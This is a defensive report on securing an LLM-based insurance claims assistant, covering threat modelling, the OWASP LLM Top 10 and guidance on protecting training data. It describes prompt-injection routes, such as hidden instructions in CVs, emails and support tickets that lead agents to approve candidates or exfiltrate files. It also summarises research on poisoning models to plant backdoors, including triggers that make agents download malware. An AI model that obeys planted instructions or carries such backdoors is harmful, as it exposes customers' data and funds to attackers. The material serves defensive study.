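# Securing AI systems from training data to daily use: data loss prevention, guardrails, grounding and penetration testing

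## The three stages of an AI system and how each can be attacked

Securing an AI system means protecting its training data, the model trained on that data, and the service through which people use the model. Most AI systems are now built around a large language model (LLM), which is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to text. These systems share the weaknesses of other software, such as stolen passwords and unpatched servers. They also have weaknesses specific to AI. Altered training examples can change a model's behaviour long after training ends, and a sentence in an incoming email can change what the system does next.

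In its yearly study of data breaches, IBM (2025) found that 13% of organisations had reported a breach of an AI model or application, and IBM (2026) put the share at roughly one in five. Of the affected organisations, 97% lacked proper access controls for AI in the earlier study and 92% in the later one. Without the matching figure for organisations that had no breach, these percentages don't show whether lacking such controls makes a breach more likely, because most organisations may lack them.

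### From collected data to a live service

A hypothetical insurer wants an AI assistant for its claims department. It will handle 50,000 messages a day, search policy documents and claim files, process incoming email, and be able to update a claim or send a reply.

The insurer downloads an open-weight model, which another organisation has trained and whose weights it has published. Weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. According to the US standards institute NIST (2025), training typically begins with pre-training on a vast quantity of mostly low-quality internet text, from which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Supervised fine-tuning follows, on a much smaller set of good example answers. In preference training, people then compare answers, a separate reward model learns to score answers as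 those people would, and the developer adjusts the language model towards higher scores. By the end, the developer is storing scraped text, example answers, preference rankings, a reward model and several generations of weights, but the insurer receives only the final weights. Anyone who can publish a web page may have contributed to the scraped text, and hired contractors may have written or ranked the answers.

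It then does its own fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, task-specific set of data. Here the data consists of past claims and the letters staff wrote about them, full of names, injuries and bank details. Data scientists, engineers and developers all need access to it, and IBM points out that most people in those roles have no security experience. An attacker could copy the data to steal private information, or carry out data poisoning, which means adding or changing data so that a model trained on it, or a system that searches it, behaves as the attacker wants.

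Poisoning can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces a well-known 2017 case in which an image classifier labelled a stop sign as a speed limit sign whenever a yellow square appeared on it. A backdoored claims model might recommend payment whenever a claim contained some odd phrase. An ordinary accuracy test would miss this because no test claim would contain the phrase.

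Training produces a model file, which people often share through a public hub such as Hugging Face. The file can contain a backdoor in its weights, or ordinary malware that runs when someone opens it. Researchers found more than 100 malicious models on Hugging Face in early 2024, and Smith and Ingram report that others exploiting the same flaw in a common file format were still turning up a year later.

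Once the service is live, it assembles a prompt for every reply. The prompt is everything the model receives: the insurer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the customer's message and any documents. The service gets these documents through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search program finds relevant passages in the policy library and claim files and adds them to the customer's question. The assistant is also an agent, because software connects the model to the claims database and the mail server so that its output can cause actions. Guardrails and data loss prevention (DLP) are two common controls for such a system. A guardrail is a check outside the main model that inspects input or output and can block, change or flag it. DLP finds sensitive data as it moves and blocks, masks or logs it before it reaches someone who should not have it.

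The insurer now stores the system prompt, the search index, conversation logs and the credentials that let the agent act. Every customer can send text to the model, and so can a stranger with no account who knows the claims department's email address. NIST's taxonomy calls the customer's capability "query access" and the stranger's "resource control", meaning the power to change material that the model takes in while running. NIST's other two capabilities, control of the training data and control of the model's weights, belong to the earlier stages.

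### Why prompt injection works

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its operator did not intend. It is direct when the user types it and indirect when it arrives inside a document, web page or email. The security non-profit OWASP ranks it first among the risks to language-model applications. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's model to approve the candidate. A repair estimate sent to the insurer could contain similar text aimed at the claims assistant.

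People often confuse injection with jailbreaking, a user's attempt to make a model produce content that its makers trained or configured it to refuse. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, defines jailbreaking as an attack on the safety filters built into the model, and injection as an attack on an application that joins trusted and untrusted text into one prompt. Usage is still inconsistent, even within IBM. Its *What is a prompt injection attack?* calls them two distinct techniques that can assist each other, but its security framework describes injection as the use of malicious prompts "to jailbreak models". The difference matters to the insurer because a model that refuses every abusive request might still forward a claim file to the wrong address, which involves no forbidden content. An indirect injection also often harms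 a user who has done nothing wrong.

The name comes from SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's text to the database engine separately, so the engine never treats the text as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token in a sequence and does not distinguish instructions from data within it.

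Developers put tags around each part of the prompt to show its role (system, user, tool output) and train the model to give some roles more authority than others. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the model's internal state preserves these roles. They wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role tags and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal state, which tag surrounded the text. Since the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the tag. They then applied it to a conversation about gardening and found that style overrode the tags. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with the entire conversation tagged as user text. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success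 rate rose from 2% where measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. The models were from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but the result explains why better tags alone have not solved prompt injection.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and offer a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models of this design. Suppose an observer sees one internal vector, the list of numbers by which the model represents a piece of text, and must guess whether it came from trusted instructions or untrusted content, each being equally likely. The lowest possible error rate is

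$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{trusted}}, P_{\text{untrusted}})\right)$$

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of vector have the same distribution to 1 when the distributions do not overlap at all. At a distance of 0.98 the best possible guesser is still wrong 1% of the time. A judge with that error rate, ruling once on each of the insurer's 50,000 daily messages, would make about 500 mistakes a day, and an attacker can keep trying until one of them is useful. The rest of the argument is that untrusted text feeds into the same computation that decides on refusals and tool use, and that a finite amount of training cannot cover the endless ways of encoding one request.

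How much this proves depends on the overlap. The overlap is certain for single words, since "the" starts out as the same vector whoever wrote it. Deeper in the model, each vector also carries information about the surrounding text, including any role tags, and there Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of proving it. The gardening experiment is decent evidence that their assumption holds for existing models. The theorem also concerns whether security can be guaranteed, not how often attacks succeed, so a model could satisfy it even if only one injection in a million worked.

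Designs that enforce separation fall outside the proof. They can do this by having an ordinary program, separate from the model, decide which actions are allowed, or by changing the model itself. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) describes small experimental models that take in the system prompt and the user's input as separate streams. Without any security training, these models resisted injection better than versions trained on the same material in one stream. For conventional models, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful practices that "do not create a hard security boundary". David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component with real privileges that an outsider may always be able to trick into using them, and designing the surrounding system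 accordingly.

### IBM's framework

IBM's Framework for Securing Generative AI, which Reed (2024) described in June as recently announced, organizes these concerns for companies deciding where to focus their security work. Three of its parts follow the life of the system: securing the data, the model and the usage. The other two, securing the infrastructure and establishing governance, apply across all three stages. Governance includes monitoring for bias and drift from the intended behaviour. VentureBeat's report on the launch described the framework as a set of guidelines rather than a single tool.

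IBM names the attacks it thinks are most likely at each stage of an AI system's life cycle. During data collection, it expects exfiltration, the copying of valuable data out of the organisation. The recommended defences are familiar ones such as encryption and access control. During model development, it expects supply-chain attacks through pretrained models from public repositories, and it also lists attacks on the interfaces through which companies rent models, and agents with excessive permissions. Once the system is in use, it expects prompt injection, denial of service by flooding the model with requests that need a lot of computation, and model theft, in which an attacker collects enough of the model's answers to train an imitation.

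The ranking is a reasonable judgement, but IBM gives no incident counts for the individual attacks. It supports the general alarm with a survey in which 96% of executives expected generative AI to make a breach likely within three years. IBM also sells products for these stages. The framework recommends Guardium for protecting data, Verify for managing access, QRadar for handling alerts and watsonx.governance for oversight, and an IBM product sheet offers Guardium AI Security for monitoring prompts and running automated penetration tests. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but the framework is likely to be clearest about the risks that IBM's products address.

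A harder problem is that some attacks cross stages. IBM's framework mentions data poisoning only under live use, as something to detect, but in the VentureBeat report IBM's security technology chief describes it as adding false data to a data set. Model inversion works in the other direction, with an attacker querying a running model to reconstruct sensitive data from its training. It was the most expensive kind of AI incident in IBM's 2026 breach study, at an average of $6.07 million, slightly more than prompt injection at $5.89 million.

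### A finer division into 32 stages

*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, August 2026) divides the same lifecycle into 32 stages across four layers: six in data, nine in model, five in distribution and twelve in application. The distribution layer, which IBM includes in model development, covers what happens between the finished model file and the running service, including updates, which can install themselves without review. The application layer ends with a retirement stage, because an old model's access keys may still work after everyone has forgotten the model.

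A new stage begins when there is a material change in who could attack, what is exposed to them, or how they would gain access to it. Engineers often treat fine-tuning and preference training as one activity, but this rule separates them because different people could corrupt each. Fine-tuning is exposed to the people who curate the example questions and answers, and preference training to those who rank answers and build the reward model. An insurer that checked every example answer would have learned nothing about the rankings. Batzolis and colleagues call the rule a guiding heuristic, and two careful analysts could apply it and count different numbers of stages.

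They also draw a loop from the application layer back to the data layer. If the insurer saves conversations and uses them in the next round of fine-tuning, customers' messages become training data, and someone with no access to the training store can poison it by chatting with the assistant. A crude form of this happened in 2016 to Microsoft's Tay chatbot, which learned from Twitter users as it talked to them. Microsoft took it down in less than a day. The claims assistant would learn in batches instead, which gives the insurer a chance to inspect the data before training.

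Batzolis and colleagues then sorted 33 provisions from two governance standards and the EU's AI Act by the layer where each applies. Of the 11 that concern data and model building, 10 shape decisions, such as which data to use. All 22 that apply from the hand-over to distribution onwards require evidence, such as documentation, logs and incident reports. The evidence requirements therefore fall mostly around deployment, although the choices that are hardest to undo are made earlier, where outsiders see least. The researchers classified the provisions themselves and say that others might place some differently, so the exact split deserves less weight than the overall pattern.

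Once it puts the assistant into service, the insurer becomes responsible for human oversight, keeping logs and telling customers that they are dealing with an AI, even though it has never seen the model's training data or preference rankings.

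## Threat modelling: deciding which controls a system needs

The insurer can't afford every security control, and some wouldn't make a claims assistant safer. Security engineers choose between controls by writing a threat model, which describes what the organisation wants to protect, who might attack it and how, and which control would protect against each kind of attack.

Threat modelling is older than language models. The team lists what it must protect, diagrams how data moves through the system, and marks each trust boundary, where data passes between parties with different rights. It then lists attackers and their routes, ranks the threats, and assigns a control and a named owner to each threat worth addressing. The owner is responsible for noticing if the control stops working.

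### Drawing the claims assistant

The insurer has to protect the personal data in its claim files. It also has to protect the ability to change claims, because anyone who can alter the bank account on an approved claim can collect the payment. The assistant's replies need to be correct, because a customer may act on what it says about cover, and the service needs to keep running.

Customers sign in to a website to chat, but anyone can send an email. An ordinary program, the controller, assembles the prompt for each message and passes it to the model. When the model's output contains a request for a claim update or a reply, the controller carries it out through a service account, which is a login for a program instead of a person. In the first design, this account can read and change every open claim.

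Data crosses a trust boundary at the website, where a customer who is allowed to see only their own claims sends text to a service with access to every claim. It crosses another at the mail server, where the sender has no access rights. A third lies between the model and its tools, where text that an outsider may have influenced becomes a database command. Data crossed two more before launch, when the model file came from a public hub and the fine-tuning data came from the claims archive.

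Customers and repair garages wrote much of what is in the claim files, which are easy to mistake for internal data in this drawing. A repair estimate with hidden instructions could arrive in March and have no effect until May, when the assistant retrieves it to answer a question about the claim.

AI security testers often skip this stage. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) draws on a review of 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on conventional red teaming. Red teaming means attacking one's own system, or having others attack it, to find failures before real attackers do. None of the AI papers reported a planning stage before the attack, when testers and client would normally agree on a threat model, and none reported scanning the surrounding software. All the AI teams attacked an AI component, which none of the conventional teams did. The review covers only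 published work, so it may miss companies whose own testers plan carefully.

Sinha and colleagues also repeat the complaint that jailbreak researchers pursue small gains in attack success rate without asking whether an attacker could find the same content through a web search. If a red team spent its week getting the claims model to write something offensive, it would test none of the boundaries where the insurer can lose money. A real attacker might steal a claims handler's password instead of attacking the model.

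### Listing threats with STRIDE

Sinha and colleagues recommend writing a profile of each likely attacker, based on intelligence about real attacks and on the system's own logs. The insurer's most obvious attacker is a dishonest claimant, who has an account and genuine paperwork and can keep trying for months. Another is a data thief who has only the email address. An employee with access to the training data could also do harm, as could someone who uploads malicious models to a public hub and has never heard of the insurer.

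Many engineers use STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999, to find the routes these people might take. Each of its six letters stands for a type of threat that violates a property a secure system should have.

Spoofing, which violates authentication, means pretending to be someone else. The thief can forge a policyholder's email address, or write an email in the style of the insurer's system prompt to exploit the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured. Tampering violates integrity, as when the employee slips false examples into the fine-tuning data. Repudiation means denying an action when no record can prove who took it. If the assistant changes a payout, the log may list only the service account, so nobody can tell whether a handler's request, a customer's message or a planted document led to the change.

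Information disclosure violates confidentiality. A customer might retrieve another customer's medical report through the search tool, or the model might reproduce a letter it memorised during fine-tuning. Denial of service violates availability, and an attacker may need very few messages to cause it in an agent. Eilon Cohen of Pillar Security, quoted by the software security company ReversingLabs, warns that one request can turn into dozens or hundreds of operations as the agent reasons, calls tools and retries failed steps. The insurer might use up its budget before its servers are overloaded.

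Elevation of privilege violates authorisation, because the attacker gains rights they should not have. *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), by the Japanese IT company NTTデータ先端技術, quotes an OWASP example close to the insurer's case. An attacker plants text in a support ticket, and a model that reads the ticket then acts with its own, higher access, for instance by copying out a database that the attacker could not have opened directly.

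Engineers usually go through the drawing and ask which of the six types of threat apply to each part. A stored file can be tampered with or disclosed but can't impersonate anybody, whereas a running program is open to all six, so the controller and the model take the longest. STRIDE assumes an attacker, so it has no clear category for a model that wrongly tells an honest customer that the policy covers flood damage.

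### Tracing an attack with MITRE ATLAS

STRIDE sorts threats by what goes wrong but doesn't describe how an attacker would cause it. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of methods for attacking AI systems. It is modelled on ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on conventional networks. ATLAS groups known attack techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at each step, and also includes countermeasures and case studies.

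In ATLAS terms, the data thief begins with reconnaissance, sending an ordinary enquiry and working out from the reply that an AI system handles the mailbox. In the execution step, an email with hidden instructions enters the prompt. Collection follows when the assistant searches the claim files, and exfiltration when it emails the results to the thief. The insurer could try to stop the attack at execution by filtering incoming mail, at collection by limiting which files the search can return, or at exfiltration by restricting who may receive replies. ATLAS's case studies mix real attacks with researchers' demonstrations, so they are good evidence that an attack is possible but not of how common it is.

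### The OWASP Top 10 for 2026

How often a threat occurs matters when ranking it, and the best-known attempt to account for this is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. Hundreds of practitioners contribute to the list. Earlier editions relied only on their judgement, but for the August 2026 edition, OWASP (2026) also checked that judgement against recorded incidents.

According to ReversingLabs, the project gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of AI harms, and 6,639 of them had enough detail for the classifiers it built to sort. The practitioners' vote made up three-quarters of the final weight and the incidents one quarter. The project leaders feared that one noisy year of data could override the vote, and wanted the incidents to count just enough to move an entry where the vote and the data differed widely.

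| 2026 | 2025 | Risk | How it could appear in the claims assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Prompt injection | A repair estimate contains instructions to the model |
| 2 | 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | A reply includes another customer's injuries |
| 3 | 6 | Excessive agency | The assistant can change every claim when its task concerns one |
| 4 | 3 | Supply chain | The downloaded model file contains malware |
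| 5 | 4 | Data and model poisoning | False examples enter the fine-tuning data |
| 6 | 10 | Unbounded consumption | One sender sets off thousands of costly searches |
| 7 | 9 | Misinformation | The assistant invents flood cover |
| 8 | 7 | Hidden context exposure | A customer extracts the system prompt, which contains a password |
| 9 | 8 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The search index returns passages from a stranger's file |
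| 10 | 5 | Improper output handling | The claims database runs the model's output as a command |

Hidden context exposure expands the category formerly called "system prompt leakage" to include tool descriptions, retrieved policy text and anything else in the prompt that users aren't supposed to see. OWASP advises assuming that outsiders can discover all of this material and keeping passwords out of it, according to an SC Media article produced with the project.

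Unbounded consumption climbed the most, by four places. The security vendor Invicti says in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) that excessive agency climbed the most, but its own figures show a rise of three places. More usefully, Invicti attributes that rise to companies now giving models tools and permissions, which is where it says the damage occurs. Larry Maccherone of the software company Lumenize told ReversingLabs that he doubts excessive agency's high ranking, because an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps. That may be true of systems whose job is to repair software, but the claims assistant does not do that job and gains nothing from being able to alter every open claim.

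Improper output handling fell five places, although OWASP widened its definition. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, attributes the fall to other risks becoming more urgent. A ranking can't show whether any risk grew or shrank in absolute terms, so the insurer shouldn't drop a control just because the risk it addresses fell in the ranking.

### Why prompt injection stayed first

Prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten on incident records alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that teams "fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". OWASP calls this a defence effect. Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that the defences are working.

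The weighting by itself doesn't obviously produce this result. Suppose OWASP had averaged each risk's position in the vote and in the incident record, with weights of three-quarters and one quarter. Prompt injection came first in the vote and at best eleventh on incidents:

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5$$

If positions were averaged, a risk placed second on both measures would average 2 and overtake injection. Sensitive information disclosure seems to have been such a risk, since it finished second overall and Invicti reports that its vote and incident record fully matched. OWASP presumably combined scores instead of positions, so a big enough lead in the vote could make up for a poor incident count. Either way, injection ranks first because of the vote.

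Alternatively, experts may overrate injection. A low count fits both explanations, so it can't decide between them. Other parts of the list give the sceptical view some support. Companies have worked for decades to prevent data leaks, yet leaks are still common in the incident record, so heavy defence doesn't generally make a problem disappear from the databases. Practitioners can also misjudge a risk badly. They voted misinformation near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by incidents, the widest gap on the list. Several of the project's sponsors also have a commercial interest, since they sell AI security products.

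But the incident record is a poor way to count injections. People reporting an incident tend to describe its outcome rather than how the attacker got in. If a planted email leads to a leaked claim file, a classifier may well count the case as sensitive information disclosure or excessive agency. Public vulnerability databases also mostly list flaws in products that many organisations use, so an attack on one insurer's private assistant would rarely appear in them. Both effects would lower the count of injections, whether or not defences were working well.

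Experiments such as the one by Ye and colleagues show that injection works when someone tries it, but not how often criminals try or how much it harms victims. Comparing companies with strong and weak defences would be a better test, because if OWASP is right, the weakly defended ones should be suffering many injections. Until someone makes that comparison, the defence effect is a plausible explanation, but the incident data doesn't establish it.

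### Ranking the insurer's own threats

The insurer can rank its threats without settling that argument, because its system differs from the average system. A common method is to multiply how often a threat is likely to succeed by how much each success would cost.

Wrong answers and prompt injection can be compared by yearly cost, here using invented figures for the wrong answers. If one in 1,000 of the assistant's 50,000 daily replies misstates the customer's cover, it makes 50 such mistakes a day, or 18,250 a year. If one in ten of those costs the insurer $200, the yearly loss is $365,000. IBM puts the average cost of a prompt injection incident at $5.89 million, so injection is the bigger threat if the insurer expects more than one successful attack every sixteen years. Successful attacks could easily be more frequent than that, because strangers can send text to a model with access to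 every open claim. If an incident cost only a tenth as much, injection would be the bigger threat only if the insurer expected more than one successful attack every nineteen months, and the ranking of the two threats would be much less certain.

Multiplying likelihood by impact works badly for rare disasters, because both numbers are guesses. A diagram in OWASP's document suggests another approach. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese IT forum, describes the diagram as three rings, with ways into the system on the outside, amplifiers in the middle and final harms at the centre. Excessive agency and hidden context exposure are amplifiers, which turn an attacker's small success into a serious one. While an attacker works inwards from any entry point, a defender starts at the centre by deciding which harm the organisation could least tolerate, then works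 outwards.

For the insurer, that harm is probably the release of claim files, followed by payments to thieves. Both depend on the third trust boundary, between the model and its tools, where the insurer can put ordinary, predictable software. This fits OWASP's advice to design systems assuming that injection will eventually succeed.

It also affects how the insurer should test. If testers send a malicious email and the model ignores it, they learn nothing about the control behind the model. They can replace the model with a short script that always requests the harmful action, and check whether the control blocks it. The first two tests in the table below work this way. The test for the model file checks whether the file's fingerprint (a short code computed from its contents) still matches. A match shows only that nobody has altered the file since the insurer approved it, so a backdoor that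 the publisher had already built in would pass.

The table lists the threats roughly in order of priority. Wrong answers come third because they are certain to happen but each one does little harm. They are also the reason for including grounding, which ties an answer to supplied sources so that people or software can check each claim against them.

| Threat | Route | Harm | Control and owner | Test that would show the control works |
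|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions make the assistant send out claim files | Stranger's email, prompt, reply tool | Exposure of medical and bank details | The controller sends replies only to the address on the claim, with data from that claim only. Owner: claims software lead | A script in place of the model requests 1,000 forbidden replies, and none leaves the mail server |
| Planted instructions change a payout account | Repair estimate in a claim file, later search, update tool | Payment to a thief | A handler phones the customer on the number already on file before any change of account. Owner: head of payments | The script requests changes on test claims, and all of them stay on hold until a handler confirms |
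| The assistant misstates the customer's cover | No attacker; the model's answer departs from the policy | Customer's loss, complaints, legal claims | Grounding in the policy text, with a handler taking over when the text gives no answer. Owner: policy wording team | Staff put several hundred questions with known answers, some of which the policy doesn't address, and count unsupported replies |
| A customer reads another customer's file | Website chat, search tool | Exposure of personal data | The search program looks only in the signed-in customer's files. Owner: data protection officer | One test customer asks for another's invented record in many different wordings, and the search never returns it |
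| Someone swaps or alters the model file | Public hub or automatic update | Malware on the server, or manipulated claim decisions | The server loads only files whose fingerprint matches the approved one. Owner: machine learning lead | Testers change one byte of the file, and the server refuses to load it |
| A sender floods the assistant with costly requests | Chat or email, repeated reasoning and tool calls | Large bills and slow service for everyone | Spending limits for each sender, and a cap on steps for each request. Owner: operations manager | A test account sends the most expensive requests it can, reaches its limit, and other customers' waiting times stay normal |

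## Protecting training data from tampering, errors and unauthorised access

The insurer plans to fine-tune its model on 20,000 past claims, each paired with the letter that staff wrote about it. If someone tampers with those files, the model will learn the behaviour the attacker wants before it answers its first customer. Honest mistakes do damage in the same way. For example, if a third of the letters predate a change in flood cover, the model may learn the old rule.

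The main official guidance is *AI Data Security* (May 2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and the cyber agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. The agencies warn of three risks: data from outside may be bad when it arrives (the supply chain risk), someone may maliciously modify data, and live data may stop resembling the data the model learned from (drift). Their ten recommendations include using trusted sources, recording where data came from, hashing and signing it, limiting access to it, encrypting it and deleting it securely.

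Most of these protections would suit any valuable database, but training data needs them more than most. An error in an ordinary database stays in one record, where someone can correct it. If a model is trained on that error, it becomes part of the model's weights, and removing it may require retraining.

### Vetting sources and recording provenance

Vetting a source means finding out who could have written or altered the data before it arrived. In the insurer's archive, staff letters are safer than documents from customers and garages, though a dishonest employee could have written some of the letters. The insurer could leave out claims that its fraud team is investigating, since they are the most likely to contain documents written to deceive.

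The NSA and its partners advise asking outside suppliers of data for formal certification that it contains no known compromised material. They also advise seeking similar assurances from the developer of any downloaded model. These assurances cover only known problems, so a supplier can honestly certify a dataset containing poison it hasn't noticed. The agencies advise against using web-crawled data that an organisation can't examine properly. The insurer can follow that advice in its own fine-tuning, but the publisher of its open-weight model almost certainly trained it on web text.

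Provenance is a record of where data came from and how it was changed. For each claim, the insurer would note the source, the date, the author of the letter and every later change. The agencies recommend keeping this record in a signed ledger that people can add to but not edit, so that nobody can alter it unnoticed. The record is most useful after something has gone wrong. If the insurer learns that a contractor was dishonest, it can find all the examples that person handled, remove them and retrain the model. Without the record, it would have to guess which examples to remove or discard the whole dataset.

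### What hashes and signatures can detect

The fingerprint that the insurer checks before loading its model file is a cryptographic hash, and a hash can protect a dataset in the same way. Changing a single digit in one claim produces a completely different hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same hash. The insurer computes the hash when it approves the dataset and again just before training. If the two hashes differ, the data has changed, and the insurer should stop the training run and find out why.

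Hashing can prevent some attacks on public datasets but not others. One it can prevent is split-view poisoning, which targets image datasets distributed as lists of web addresses, from which each user downloads the images. When a website's registration lapses, an attacker can buy the address and put different images there, so later users download images the curator never saw. According to the agencies, controlling enough of such a dataset to poison it often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. Hashing prevents this if the curator publishes a hash for every image and users discard any download that doesn't match.

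In frontrunning poisoning, an attacker alters data just before it is collected. Wikipedia publishes snapshots of its text twice a month at known times, so an attacker can insert false text just before a snapshot, leaving volunteers no time to correct it. Research that the agencies cite found that attackers could alter as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. Hashing the snapshot doesn't reveal the tampering, because the false text was already there when the curator computed the hash. The agencies recommend taking the snapshots in random order, or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check them.

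An attacker who can replace a dataset may also be able to replace a hash stored beside it. A digital signature solves this problem because producing one requires a secret key, while anyone can check it with the matching public key. The agencies recommend that the original data be signed and that each revision be signed by the person who made it, using signature standards designed to withstand quantum computers. A valid signature shows who approved the data, but the data may already have been poisoned when that person signed it.

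### Who can read the data and who can change it

An attacker needs read access to steal the insurer's claims and write access to poison them, but few jobs require both. Data scientists can do much of their work on a masked copy, in which realistic invented details replace the private ones. The training program only has to read the approved dataset. Annotators, who label or write examples, can submit their work to a holding area for a second person to approve, so a thief with one stolen password can't alter the training data alone.

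Encryption protects the data on a stolen disk, but it won't stop a dishonest employee with a valid login, because the system decrypts the data for them. The agencies also advise giving a system's output the same classification as its input. A draft letter based on a medical report would then need the same protection as the report.

### How poisoned examples plant a backdoor

Hashes, signatures and permissions protect data after someone has approved it. Finding data that was poisoned before approval is much harder because of the way models learn.

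During fine-tuning, a program compares the model's output with the example answer and adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. Over many examples, the model learns which features of the input predict which answers. An attacker can exploit this by adding repair estimates that all contain the same odd phrase, each paired with a letter recommending full payment. Nothing else in the data predicts that recommendation so reliably, so the model learns to associate the phrase with full payment. The thousands of estimates without the phrase still teach it to assess other claims normally.

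*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control some percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to poison. The researchers, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. These taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

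One hundred poisoned documents were too few for the attack to work, but 250 were enough for models of every size tested, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 means the text is noticeably broken, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

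Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the insurer's situation. In one, GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer in German after a trigger. The attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety poisoned letters would be less than half a percent of the insurer's 20,000.

A likely reason is that clean examples don't contain the trigger, so adding more of them does little to change what the model learns from the poisoned ones. This weakens the case for one recommendation in the joint guidance, to add clean data until it outnumbers the poisoned data and the model "forgets" the poison. The agencies say this works only when there are few poisoned examples, but in these experiments a few were enough to compromise the model.

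The gibberish this backdoor produces is easy to spot and of little use to an attacker except as vandalism. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether such backdoors survive the full training of a commercial assistant, or whether more complicated behaviour takes more poisoned documents.

### From gibberish to harmful actions

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues addressed both questions in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that would download and run an attacker's program. The largest agent issued this command on 92.7% of test prompts when 0.1% of the text (roughly 500,000 documents) was poisoned and the trigger was an ordinary-looking kind of file path.

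That figure counts a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a success rate of about 8% per attempt would produce it. The measure is fair for an agent that meets the trigger many times, but it doesn't show that the agent usually obeyed. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the figure was 10.5%, and in a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents it was 1.4%. Souly and colleagues had far more success with 250 documents, which suggests that a harmful action that has to survive later training is much harder to plant than gibberish. Less reassuringly, the attack succeeded more often on larger models, and the poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests.

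An outsider would also have to get the documents into the training set. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of doing this through the public comment sections of websites. They found comments on 3.4% of a sample of crawled pages. When they replaced comments in stored copies of those pages with planted text, 71.9% of it survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of what remained passed the usual filters for length, language and quality:

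$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

An attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents, because most pages don't accept comments. Automated posting makes that feasible. Placing the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiment would take nearly 400 million pages. These estimates come from one filtering pipeline, and websites' own spam controls could lower the attacker's odds further. Graf and colleagues suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately, and place less trust in pages where anyone can post without an account.

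### Annotators and machine-generated data

Hired annotators already have access to fine-tuning data, and Souly and colleagues point out that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply it, although researchers know less about how practical that is. In preference training, an attacker can poison the data without writing any text. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes swapping the "chosen" and "rejected" labels whenever the trigger appears in a prompt.

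The insurer can have two annotators work independently on some of the same items and limit how many examples any one person contributes. If 90 poisoned examples are enough, an annotator who writes 500 letters could supply them all. Many companies mix in test items with known answers, but these catch careless annotators better than malicious ones, who can work honestly whenever the trigger is absent.

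Companies also use one model to write training examples for another. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to feel warmly about a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, while giving short answers to everyday questions. They deleted every answer in which a keyword search or another model detected the target, then trained other models on the rest. A typical remaining example converts 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit. After training on answers written by Google's Gemma, GPT-4.1 still named Reagan as its favourite in response to 80% of test questions.

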